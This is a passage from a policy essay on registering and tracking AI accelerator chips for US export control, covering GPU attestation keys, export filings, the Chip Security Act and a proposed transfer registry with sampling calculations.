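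The format may change soon. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, propose a common token for an Intel processor and the Nvidia GPUs attached to it. Their July draft defines fields for a GPU's manufacturer and model but none for its UEID. A UEID appears only in the sample token, deep inside a list of matched components, and it is clearly a placeholder because its value decodes to the numbers 1 to 15 in order. A registry that expects the UEID in a fixed place might have to be reprogrammed.

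### Which key a filing should cite

The draft does define an optional token field, akpub, for a public key belonging to the GPU. This is the attestation key, which a firmware update can change. If a filing rule identified chips by akpub, a company could file correctly, update its firmware, and then fail an inspection even though it had not replaced or moved any chips.

The filing should cite the device key, which stays the same for the life of the chip. The device key signs the attestation key's certificate, and the attestation key signs the report, so the checker can connect the report to the device key. A smuggler can easily copy a genuine H100's device identity certificate, which is not secret, but to use it, the smuggler would also need an attestation certificate signed with that H100's device key.

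A compact way to cite the key is by its fingerprint, the hash of its public half:

fingerprint = SHA-256(public device key in DER form)

DER is a standard way to write a key as a sequence of bytes. A rule has to specify the form because the same key can be stored in several ways, and each gives a different hash. For example, many programs save keys as text files, and the hash of such a file differs from the hash of the same key in DER form. If a buyer and a seller used different forms, the fingerprints they filed for the same chip would not match.

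The result has 256 bits, so even in a registry of 100 million accelerators, the chance that any two different keys share a fingerprint by accident is less than one in 10^61.

Nvidia already uses such hashes to identify the certificates behind its reference files, and gives a one-line command that computes a SHA-256 "thumbprint" from a file. A filing could likewise list a hash of the whole device identity certificate, which would be slightly easier to compute than a hash of the key. But a certificate also includes its issuer, serial number and dates. If Nvidia reissued a certificate for the same key, perhaps to correct a mistake, the hash of the certificate would change but the hash of the key would not.

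I would not leave out the UEID entirely.

 The fingerprint does not appear in Nvidia's tokens, so an inspector can compute it only from the certificates that come with the original report. Someone who receives just the token has the UEID and nothing else to match. Listing both costs little, and the identifying part of an entry might look like this, with invented values apart from Intel's sample UEID:

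| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Nvidia B200 |
| Device key fingerprint | 7c1e09b4 5fa3d268 e0917b3c 2d84f65a 91c7e03b 68fd124e a5309c7d f1b62e48 |
| UEID | 837261094523781640293857164029385710264938571204 |
| Board serial number | 1650226014738 |

An inspector with a signed report would take the device identity certificate from the certificate chain, hash its public key, and search the filing for the result. Nobody should type these numbers by hand. The rule should also require filers to store the UEID as text, because common spreadsheet programs keep only the first 15 digits of a long number.

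### GPUs that cannot attest

The A100, Nvidia's main AI accelerator before the H100, cannot produce this kind of proof, although US export rules have covered it since 2022. According to Nvidia, its GPUs have authenticated their own firmware since the Volta generation, and the next two generations added protections such as encrypted firmware. Attested startup and the on-die root of trust that anchors the chain described above arrived only with Hopper, the H100's generation. A registry could still list A100s by board serial number, but an inspector would have no signature to check.

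Intel's service supports the H100 and the B200, and its software for collecting evidence also covers the H200 and B100. Neither list includes gaming cards, even though the fastest of them are useful for AI.

Attestation requires a correctly set up server as well as a suitable GPU. Nvidia supports attestation for confidential computing only inside a confidential virtual machine, a software computer whose memory the processor encrypts. This requires a recent AMD or Intel processor with the right feature switched on. A change to the H100's stored setting for confidential mode takes effect only after a reset that erases the GPU's memory. A cloud company that normally runs its H100s without this mode would have to stop its customers' work and restart the machines before an inspector could check them.

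Inspections may become less disruptive. Kostal and colleagues note that a GPU can also attest "out of band", as part of a data centre's infrastructure. This usually means attesting through the server's management controller, without involving the operating system or the customer's programs. If Nvidia makes this widely available, a company could attest thousands of GPUs overnight while they keep working.

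### AMD, Intel and Google

Other manufacturers' accelerators are harder to fit into such a scheme. AMD and Intel both sell AI accelerators, but their well-established attestation is for their server processors. A signed message from an AMD processor identifies that processor, and would be just as valid if someone had removed all the accelerators next to it. Intel's guide to GPU attestation covers Nvidia's GPUs, not Intel's.

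Google has a similar gap. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists four possible values for the hardware model, all of which describe kinds of virtual machine, not TPUs. Google's service does accept attestation reports from Nvidia GPUs in three configurations, according to Google Cloud.

A common format would make it easier to compare chips from different companies. An IETF (2026) draft from May proposes one for the evidence that devices such as GPUs give to a virtual machine. But a format would only specify where the identifier goes, so each manufacturer would still have to put a permanent key in every chip, certify it, and keep the certificates available for as long as people use the chips.

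### What a valid result proves

Suppose an inspector sends a nonce, receives a valid report and finds the fingerprint in a company's filing. The inspector then knows that something with access to the chip's attestation key signed the report after the inspector chose the nonce. The certificates show that Nvidia certified the device key behind it, and the revocation check shows that Nvidia had not withdrawn that certificate. If the hashes also match, the GPU reported approved firmware. Nvidia describes attestation as proving that the hardware is "genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware".

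The result does not show who owns the chip or where it is, and the inspector has to assume that nobody has copied the key. Nor does the result identify the board, because the device key stays with the package. Version 3.0 of Nvidia's token has an optional field that lists identifiers for the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, which is the closest it comes to describing the GPU's surroundings. In the H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested, each of the eight GPUs connects to all four switches. Eight reports pointing to the same four switches would be good evidence that the GPUs were in one machine, but an inspector would still have to read the board serial numbers from the stickers.

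## What ownership filings must state now, and what bills would add

US export rules do not routinely require a filing in which an inspector could look up a chip's computed fingerprint. The standard export filing describes a shipment by type, quantity, value and recipient, and has no field for an accelerator's device key or serial number. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass as part of the annual defence bill, would let the government keep a record of exported AI chips, but it does not specify how that record would identify individual chips.

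### What exporters file today

A company that ships accelerators out of the United States normally files Electronic Export Information, an online declaration to the Census Bureau and US customs. The Census Bureau's Foreign Trade Regulations list the fields. For a shipment of 100 servers with eight B200s each, the main entries might look like this (all the values are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
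| Exporter | Example Servers Inc., California |
| Ultimate consignee (the final recipient abroad) | Example Cloud, Kuala Lumpur |
| Export control classification | 4A090 |
| Description | Servers with AI accelerators |
| Quantity | 100 |
| Value | $40 million |
| Export licence | Licence number |

The classification is a code for the controls that apply to a product. 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The quantity here is 100 because the exporter is selling servers, which together contain 800 accelerators. A filing for another hundred servers of the same model, sold to the same customer, would differ only in details such as the date.

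If the shipment needs a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. On the standard application form, the exporter gives the manufacturer, model number, quantity, price and technical description, as well as the buyer, the end-user and the intended use. The model number can distinguish an H200 from an H20, which Nvidia's attestation result may not do, but it can't identify an individual chip because every H200 of the same type shares it. The form does not require serial numbers. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and some may require lists of serial numbers, but BIS keeps most licences confidential, so this is hard to confirm.

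Foreign buyers sometimes sign a declaration too. On one BIS form, the buyer and the final recipient state whether they will use the goods themselves, process them or resell them. The declaration is useful evidence if they lied, but it covers the order as a whole rather than each item in it.

These filings also don't cover many chip transfers. Export law distinguishes an export from the United States, a re-export from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer, in which a chip gets a new end-user or use without leaving the country. All three may require a licence, but normally only an export from the United States requires a US export filing. In the Super Micro case, only the first leg of the alleged route, from the United States to Taiwan, would have required one. Many other accelerators are made and assembled in Asia and reach their buyers without entering the United States.

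### Used cars already have a field for this

For some goods, the American export filing does identify the individual item. Someone exporting a used car, even one worth $5,000, must enter its vehicle identification number, the 17-character code assigned by the manufacturer, along with the number and issuing state of its ownership certificate. If the car is leaving by sea or air, the owner must also present it and its papers to customs at least 72 hours before export. These rules are meant to stop thieves from shipping stolen cars abroad. AI servers don't need individual entries, so a $40 million shipment can be filed as "quantity: 100".

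Doing the same for accelerators would require little data. A list of 800 fingerprints at 64 characters each is about 51 kilobytes, much smaller than a typical phone photo. It would be harder to get the right fingerprints to the exporter, who may never switch the servers on.

### The 2026 rule on sales to China

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on selling China some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The new rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes the policy as more favourable to applicants who meet certain requirements.

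According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Chinese buyer must have adopted procedures for complying with export rules, including screening its own customers. An independent third party must also test the product in the United States to verify its performance and security. These conditions concern the buyer's conduct and the type of product, so an inspector could not use them to determine which H200 went to which company.

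That could matter a lot, because the relaxation applies only to exports from the United States. According to Covington, BIS still presumes it will deny applications to re-export these chips to China or transfer them within it. Suppose BIS licenses 10,000 H200s for company A and 5,000 for company B. B secretly passes 1,000 of its chips to a military laboratory and replaces them with 1,000 that it buys from A without a licence. An auditor counting B's chips would find 5,000, the number licensed. An audit of A would reveal that 1,000 chips are missing but not where they went. If the auditor at B had a list of the chips licensed to each company, they would see that 1,000 of the chips there were licensed to A.

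A laboratory could make such a list during the required testing. It has to switch a chip on to measure its performance, and could save the chip's device certificate at the same time. The list would cover the whole shipment only if the laboratory tested every chip rather than a sample.

For now, the rule may matter more as a precedent than in practice. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences.

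### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Bill Huizenga, a Republican US representative from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The original text covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, and has four main parts.

The first is a requirement for location verification. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require that, before anyone exports a covered product, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, the product has a mechanism that can verify its location. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical security measure.

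The second is a duty to report problems. A company with an export licence would have to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a product was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. But a licence holder that hears "some H100s" have turned up in Shenzhen may not be able to tell whether it exported them, unless it kept a list of the individual chips it sent.

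Third, the Commerce Department would study further mechanisms within a year, and would have to require any it judged appropriate within another two years. The study would cover ways to check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how a chip works if someone has acquired it illegally.

The part most relevant to ownership filings is a short enforcement clause. It says the department "may" verify the ownership and location of an exported product, keep a record of each product's location and current end-user, and require licence holders to supply the information for that record. The clause does not mention a serial number, key or other identifier.

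### Audits and company statements as alternatives

The bill became more flexible as it moved through Congress. A draft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed a year instead of 180 days and added a list of acceptable mechanisms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said that exporters of advanced chips need confidence that their chips will not end up with the Chinese military.

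In June 2026 the bill's sponsor offered a similar text as an addition to the defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists these mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the end-user is supposed to keep the products
- periodic attestations by a company with headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation that the Commerce Department considers reliable
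- location checks that measure how quickly a product replies to a trusted server
- other mechanisms, or combinations of them, that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the product

In the bill, an "attestation" is a company's statement that all its products are accounted for, which differs from the term's meaning in Nvidia's documents. A manager could sign one without switching on any chips. But the bill does require the company to certify that it keeps secure control over the use, repair and disposal of the products, which would exclude a reseller that keeps no control over its stock after shipping it.

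All of these mechanisms work better if the checker knows which chips to expect. An audit without a list of identifiers can establish only how many servers are in the room. An audit that relies on chassis numbers has the weakness that Sun allegedly exploited with a hair dryer. Rehman (2026) also objects, in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. An owner with a few weeks' warning could borrow or fake the missing hardware, and Rehman notes that nuclear inspectors make some visits unannounced to avoid this problem.

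Location checks use the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the server sends its message, the device that replied is at most

distance = 300 × *t* / 2 kilometres

away. For example, a server in Singapore that gets a reply within 10 milliseconds knows that the device is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. This rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. The owner can make a device look further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer.

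The calculation locates the device that sent the reply, which might be an ordinary computer replying in place of a smuggled accelerator. If the reply must carry a new signature from the device key, the server can also identify which chip sent it. The June text calls for "secure software- or firmware-enabled mechanisms" but does not require a signature from a key unique to the chip. The Commerce Department could add that requirement in its regulations.

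### What the government's record would contain

The table compares three versions of the bill. The middle column draws on the passages Rehman quotes and on the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an official cost estimate.

| | As introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Defence bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
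| What counts as a mechanism | Must verify location | Includes audits, company statements and location checks | Includes audits, company statements and location checks |
| Reports of suspected diversion or tampering | Required | Required | Left to the Commerce Department |
| Record of locations and end-users | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Who can be made to supply information | Licence holders | Companies that make, sell or transfer the chips | Anyone involved, from design to licensed transfer |

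Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help enforce export controls now and could help verify an international treaty later. That seems right, but a compulsory record would still need better-defined contents. Neither the original bill nor the June amendment specifies an identifier, and their wording leaves three other gaps.

The department may verify ownership, but the clause about the record mentions only "the location and current end-user", and the end-user may not be the owner. For example, a finance firm might own a group of H100s and lease them to a cloud company, which rents them by the hour to a start-up. The amendment leaves unclear whether the end-user is the cloud company or the start-up, and the record need not name the finance firm. The end-user is arguably the more useful name for export enforcement, since the alleged lie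 in the Super Micro case was about who would use the servers, but an ownership record would need to name the owner too.

It is also unclear what one entry would cover, because a "covered integrated circuit product" can be a chip or a computer that contains chips. A server with eight B200s could take up one, eight or nine entries, depending on whether the department lists the server, its chips or both. The June amendment solves some of the other counting problems. It excludes ordinary processors and network switch chips, so the Grace processors and NVSwitches in a rack should not count as accelerators. It also excludes products not designed or marketed for data centres, which would keep most gaming cards, with their unreliable serial numbers, out of the record.

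Finally, the bill does not require a report whenever a chip changes hands, although the word "current" suggests that someone updates the record. The department could demand information, but would presumably have to do so repeatedly to keep the record current. The amendment also states that it does not direct the department to apply its requirements to products in the United States, so a chip could have several American owners before its first entry in the record.

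The department might be able to require the missing identifier without another law. The June text lets it demand "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms". If the mechanism is a signed location check, the device's public key is essential, because nobody can verify the signature without it. If the mechanism is an audit, a list of the chips to look for should qualify. A regulation could then require companies to report device key fingerprints and board serial numbers together. But a later administration could just as easily withdraw the regulation or decline to write it.

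The budget estimate suggests that Congress has not planned for a large registry. The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee version to require 10 additional full-time employees and cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. It says these employees would finish the regulations, process licence applications, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, but does not mention maintaining a list of individual chips. It also expects the information that the department might request to be "readily available" to companies. Customers' names and board serial numbers probably are, but a reseller would have no routine reason to know a device key.

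### Progress in Congress

As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act had a good chance of passing. Its supporters have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reproduced by Senator Banks's office, said that a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include it. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

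Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. As of that report, on 4 December, Congress had not released the final text of the defence bill but was expected to within days. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 per cent.

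The final wording could differ from the June amendment, and small changes would matter greatly for ownership filings. For example, the bill would require a registry if it said "shall maintain a record" but would only permit one if it said "may maintain a record". Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said in the 3 December hearing that chips leaving the United States should be tagged with their destination country. A tag showing only the country would help catch smugglers but would not identify the chip's owner.

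### Whether tracking is feasible

The chip industry has opposed the bill, partly by arguing that tracking would not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group for American chip companies, objected in March 2026. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls location verification unreliable and ineffective at scale. It also compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip the US government promoted in the 1990s that let officials read users' messages. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

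The comparison works better against a remote switch that disables chips than against a list of public keys. Such a switch would tempt hackers, and the June amendment says that it does not direct the department to require one. A stolen list would be much less dangerous. It would reveal who has which chips, which could be commercially sensitive, but the thief could not use it to control or impersonate a chip.

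Nvidia seems to have been less pessimistic in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois and one of the bill's original cosponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told him the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of the magazine's report. This is one side's account of a private conversation, but Nvidia's later actions fit it well. On 30 November, Faisal reports, the company announced that some foreign customers would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a program of its own that can keep track of processors so that the US government can audit them. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

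So tracking is probably feasible for customers who cooperate. The announcement is weaker evidence that it would work on smugglers, who could disconnect a server from the internet or refuse to install the software. But missing reports can still be useful. If 200 of 800 chips suddenly stop reporting after a year of daily reports, an inspector has a good reason to visit and, if the reports identify each chip, knows which 200 to ask for.

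### Registration at manufacture

A registry could also begin at the factory. Before the 2024 US election, Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum that manufacturers register each high-end AI chip with BIS and that owners report every later transfer. These two requirements differ greatly in difficulty.

Registration would require the government to work with only two or three American sellers, since Nvidia and AMD together had more than 95 per cent of the market by the group's estimate. Google and others that design chips for their own data centres mostly rent out access to them, so they would have fewer transfers to report. Manufacturers are also the best source of identifiers. Nvidia has to know each chip's public device key to certify it, and could send BIS the fingerprint along with the product name and board serial number.

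Requiring companies to report transfers would be harder. American rules already require this for some military goods, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring two foreign companies to report a sale between them. The United States could try expanding its foreign direct product rules, which apply American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. A company that failed to report could lose access to future chips. The group expected allied governments to object to this as overreach and doubted that BIS could enforce it without more money.

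The proposal's summary doesn't specify which identifier a manufacturer would register. It rejects on-chip security features because they would be difficult to implement and could probably be bypassed, and concludes that the government was unlikely to require them. That argument was reasonable for features that would need new hardware, but a registry could use the device keys that Nvidia has built into its data-centre GPUs since the H100, and would need board serial numbers only for older chips such as the A100.

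Another 2024 report, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and others, suggests an international registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report all transfers. Each chip could have a unique identifier to make smuggling harder. This goes further than the Chip Security Act, which never mentions a unique identifier. But the term could mean a number engraved on the package, an ECID or a device key, and a smuggler can copy an engraved number with an engraving tool.

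American gun law is a working example of registration at manufacture. Licensed manufacturers must mark each firearm with a serial number, and licensed dealers must record that number and the buyer's name at each sale. When police find a gun at a crime scene, federal officials can trace it from the manufacturer through the wholesaler and dealer to the first retail buyer. The trace often ends there because federal law does not require private owners to record a resale. An accelerator registry that collected reports only from Nvidia and its distributors would also miss second-hand sales, which are an obvious route for smugglers.

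A rule on transfers would also have to define a transfer. A sale clearly counts, but a company can also lease its chips, pledge them as loan collateral or send them to a foreign subsidiary. If one cloud company buys another, thousands of accelerators may change owners without being moved. The used-car system handles many of these cases with an ownership certificate that can also name a lender. Neither registry proposal sets out such fields. At a minimum, each report would need the chip's identifier, the old and new holders, the date, the location, and whether the new holder owns the chip or only operates it.

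## Linking a filing to a device key at each transfer

A registry could keep filings linked to device keys throughout a chip's life by adding an entry when the chip is made, each time it changes owner and when it is scrapped. No government appears to run such a registry for accelerators, but most of the components it would need already exist.

| Step | Inputs | Output | Who could lie |
|---|---|---|---|
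| Manufacture | ECID, public half of the device key, board serial number | An opening entry that ties the three together, signed by the manufacturer | The manufacturer, or an employee with access to its database, could leave chips out |
| First sale | The seller's list of fingerprints, and signed replies from the running chips | A transfer entry signed by the seller and the buyer | The seller could ship different chips, the buyer could deny receiving some, or both could sign a false list |
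| Resale | The same, plus a check that the seller is the registered owner | Another transfer entry | The same parties, or a thief using the owner's signing key |
| Scrapping | A last signed reply if the chip still works, and a statement from the recycler | A closing entry | The owner or the recycler could sell the chip instead |

The two signatures on a sale protect the seller and the buyer from each other. Dixon, Cui and Guin use a similar rule in *Blockchain-based Framework for Securing Integrated Circuits in the Supply Chain*, where a chip's ownership changes only after both a transfer entry and a confirmation. A seller can't register a chip in someone else's name by mistake or to escape responsibility for it. The seller remains the registered owner until the buyer confirms.

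Two signatures can't stop a seller and a buyer from colluding. They could sign for 1,000 chips and send them all to China, and the entries would still look correct. But the buyer would be on record as the owner of those particular chips and would have to produce them at the next inspection.

### Joining the identifiers at the factory

The three identifiers in the opening entry come from different stages of manufacture, so it is probably easiest to collect them all during the final test of the finished board, when the chip has power and the tester can read its certificate.

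The electronics industry has been working on a common way to keep such records. Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* describes SEMI T26, a standard for tracing how dies go into packages and packages onto boards, and who is responsible for each step. The standard was about to be published when the article appeared.

The fingerprint already identifies the chip, but the ECID has two other uses. First, if a chip no longer starts and so cannot sign a message, a laboratory may still be able to read its ECID through the test pins. Second, the ECID connects each key to the chip factory's own count. If the factory delivered 10,000 good dies for a single-die product and the manufacturer registered only 9,500 keys, the manufacturer should be able to explain what happened to the other 500 dies, some of which will have failed during packaging.

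### Selling chips that are still in their boxes

The buyer's challenge is the hardest part of the procedure, because an accelerator cannot sign anything without power. A server may pass through two or three distributors on its way to a data centre, and none of them has a commercial reason to unpack it and turn it on.

The registry could deal with this by separating the signatures from the challenge. Each distributor would sign for the list of fingerprints without running the chips, and the registry would mark the entry "listed". The first company to run the chips would challenge them and change the mark to "checked".

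On the usual route, the server's builder normally tests each finished server under load before shipping it, and the final buyer starts it after installation. Both companies could collect the signed replies automatically while the machines are already running.

The final check needs a deadline, perhaps 60 days after delivery, or buyers could put it off indefinitely by saying the accelerators are not installed yet. Some honest buyers would miss the deadline because accelerators can wait months for a new data centre to be connected to power. An inspector could ask such a buyer to start a few servers chosen at random.

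A late check also makes it harder to assign blame. Suppose a server leaves its builder with eight checked chips, passes through three distributors, and arrives with two of the chips replaced. The signatures show who accepted responsibility for the server and when, but not who replaced the chips. One solution is to make each seller liable to the next buyer for any mismatch. The last distributor would pay, then claim against the one before, so all three would have a reason to inspect seals and occasionally start a server to check its chips' keys.

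A radio tag could make the listing step easier. *CDTA*, a proposal for tracing small connected devices, puts a tag on the circuit board. The tag stores data from the chips and can be read with the power on or off. If such a tag held the fingerprint, warehouse staff could record it without turning on the hardware, although a server's metal case might block the signal. The tag would help catch honest mistakes but wouldn't stop a smuggler, who could copy its contents or move it to another board.

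### Leases, cloud rental and company sales

A lease changes who runs a chip but not who owns it, so the record needs separate fields for the owner and the operator. Both companies would sign an entry at the start of the lease, and the operator would challenge the chips, because the owner may be a finance firm that never sees them. Recording the operator also makes it less useful to disguise a sale as a ten-year lease.

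Cloud rental is different because the customer never has the hardware. One GPU could have hundreds of customers in a month, and recording each one would make the useful entries hard to find. The cloud company should stay on the record as the operator. If a government wants to know who is renting the computing power, it needs the company's customer records, which a chip registry can't replace.

If one company buys all of another's hardware, each chip gets a new owner, and the two companies would file one list of all the chips. The chips are already running, so the buyer can challenge them all in place. If the buyer acquires the other company's shares instead, that company still legally owns its chips, so no chip entry needs to change, even though someone new controls them. To record the change of control, the registry would need a separate table of companies and their parents, where one new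 line could cover 50,000 accelerators.

### Closing the entry

Many chips reach a recycler because they have stopped working, so they often will not be able to sign a last reply. The registry would then depend on the recycler's word.

*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) considers a recycler that puts new markings on old chips and sells them. Under its proposed design, CITADEL, a central register marks the chip as decommissioned and nobody can enrol it again. The chip also stores its own status and checks it the first time it starts in each stage of its life.

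For an accelerator without that feature, the closed entry is the only protection. An inspector who finds the chip can match its key to the closed entry, but the entry does nothing if the chip goes to a data centre hidden from inspectors. For a large batch of working chips, a government may therefore want someone to witness the destruction.

### A sample record

The record for one B200 might look like this after a sale to a leasing firm. All values are invented except Intel's sample UEID.

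| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Set at manufacture** | |
| Product | Nvidia B200 |
| Device key fingerprint | 7c1e09b4 … f1b62e48 (64 characters in full) |
| UEID | 837261094523781640293857164029385710264938571204 |
| ECIDs | Lot 48213, wafer 12, column 5, row 9; lot 48213, wafer 14, column 2, row 6 |
| Board serial number | 1650226014738 |
| **Added at this transfer** | |
| Entry number | 3 |
| Hash of entry 2 | e92b7f10 … 04ac6d35 |
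| Type of transfer | Sale |
| Previous owner | Example Servers Inc., California |
| New owner | Example Leasing, Singapore |
| Operator | Example Cloud, Kuala Lumpur |
| Location | Address of the data centre |
| Date of transfer | 14 May 2027 |
| Status | Checked on 2 June 2027 |
| Nonce | 5d08c3fa … 91be2740 |
| Hash of the signed report | b1f4960e … 7723da58 |
| Signatures | Example Servers, Example Leasing, Example Cloud |

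There are two ECIDs because a B200 has two GPU dies. The hash of the previous entry makes it harder to rewrite the chip's history, since if someone changed entry 2, its hash would no longer match the one recorded in entry 3.

The nonce and the hash of the report let an auditor re-examine the evidence later. The parties should keep the original report and certificates as well as NVIDIA's token, because the token lacks the fingerprint.

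The signatures are useful only if the registry knows whose they are. Each company would have to register a public key under its legal name, and replace the key if someone stole it.

### Sorting the results of a check

Before accepting a sale, the registry's software should confirm that the seller is the registered owner of every chip on the list. This would stop a thief from selling stolen chips under their own name. The software should then compare the list with the chips that responded.

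```
listed   = fingerprints in the filing
register = fingerprints of all registered chips
replies  = fingerprints from valid signed replies,
           one for each accelerator tested

for each different fingerprint f in replies:
    if f occurs more than once in replies:  duplicate key
    else if f is in listed:                 matched
    else if f is in register:               key owned by someone else
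    else:                                   unknown key

for each fingerprint f in listed:
    if f is not in replies:                 filed but not seen
```

For a sale, *listed* contains the chips in the filing. For an inspection, it contains every chip the register assigns to the company at that site.

Each result suggests a different explanation. An unknown key with a valid manufacturer's certificate belongs to a genuine chip that nobody registered, perhaps because it is older than the registry. A key owned by someone else could mean theft or an unreported sale. It could also mean a packing mistake, since this group includes the seller's own unlisted chips, along with chips reported as scrapped. A chip that is filed but not seen may be in China or switched off for repair. A duplicate key is the most alarming result because two accelerators should never share one. Someone may have copied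 the key, or one chip may be responding to checks for two.

A dummy never appears in the list of replies, so the tester should record every slot that doesn't answer. The missing chip will also be listed as filed but not seen.

The last loop makes sense only if the buyer has tested every chip. If the buyer tests only a sample, most of the listed chips will be missing from the replies because nobody tested them.

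### When 20 of 1,000 accelerators are wrong

Suppose a buyer receives 125 servers with eight accelerators each. The seller's filing lists 1,000 fingerprints, but someone has replaced 20 of the chips. Of the 20 substitutes, 12 belong to a company in another country and 8 are genuine older chips that nobody registered. If the buyer tests everything, the matching rule gives these results:

| Result | Number |
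|---|---|
| Matched | 980 |
| Key owned by someone else | 12 |
| Unknown key | 8 |
| Duplicate key | 0 |
| Filed but not seen | 20 |

The first four rows add up to the 1,000 chips in the servers. The matched and missing chips add up to the 1,000 in the filing.

A buyer who wants to test only a sample can work out the chance of finding at least one substitute:

P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

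*N* is the number of accelerators, *k* the number of substitutes and *n* the size of the sample. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no substitutes. With *N* = 1,000, *k* = 20 and *n* = 150, the fraction is 0.037, so the chance of finding at least one substitute is about 96 per cent.

A sample of 150 leaves out 85 per cent of the chips, so it has an 85 per cent chance of missing any given substitute. The chance that it misses all 20 is about 0.85 to the power of 20, or just under 4 per cent.

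| Check | Servers to open or start | Substitutes found if the labels are copies | Substitutes found after an honest packing mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 1,000 board labels | 125 opened | 0 | 20 |
| Attest all 1,000 chips | 125 started | 20 | 20 |
| Attest 150 chips at random | About 91 started | At least one with 96% probability, and 3 on average | The same |

Reading labels catches a warehouse worker who loads the wrong boards, but not a smuggler who copies the right numbers.

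The sample saves less work than its size suggests, because the 150 chips would be spread over about 91 of the 125 servers, and the buyer would have to start all 91. Checking every chip in 19 servers would cover 152 chips with far fewer servers to start, but a seller who expected this could put all 20 substitutes in three servers. The buyer would then have only a 39 per cent chance of picking at least one of those three. The buyer should therefore choose individual chips, or choose many more servers.

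Sampling is also unreliable for detecting small thefts. With five substitutes instead of 20, a sample of 150 chips has about a 56 per cent chance of including at least one. With a single substitute, the chance is 15 per cent. The buyer would need to sample 204 chips for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of 20 substitutes.

A buyer who is going to run all the servers anyway should attest every chip, since a script can do it with little extra effort per chip. Sampling suits inspectors and distributors, who would have to start the machines just for the test. If they find one substitute, they should test the rest, because a sample of 150 will on average leave out 17 of the 20 substitutes.

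### Signatures at each handover

Researchers who study counterfeit chips have already proposed parts of this procedure. *End-to-End Traceability of ICs in Component Supply Chain for Fighting Against Recycling* (Zhang and Guin, 2020) proposes a scheme to stop people from selling used chips as new. According to Cankaya, each company in the supply chain signs the chip's ECID together with a record of the handover, so a buyer can check an unbroken series of signatures from the chip factory onward.

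The scheme mainly prevents anyone who has signed for a chip from later denying that they had it. Its weakness for accelerators is that only the companies sign, so a counterfeit that reports a genuine chip's ECID would inherit that chip's history. Signing the fingerprint of the device key instead of the ECID, and having the buyer challenge the chip to prove it holds that key, would fix this.

Later proposals keep the signatures and change the identifier or the ledger. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) allows the identifier to be either an ECID or a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences between chips. *ICtoken* (2024) gives each chip a digital token, and the tokens of several chips can form the basis of a token for a whole product. This would suit a server with eight accelerators.

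These designs use a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member can secretly change. A blockchain can still preserve a false entry, so it is still necessary to challenge the chip.

Dixon and colleagues also refuse to register devices from brokers outside their group of members. That makes sense for keeping counterfeits out of a factory, but a government tracking accelerators needs to register those devices, since outside brokers are among the people most likely to handle diverted chips.

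### Vouchers that name the next owner

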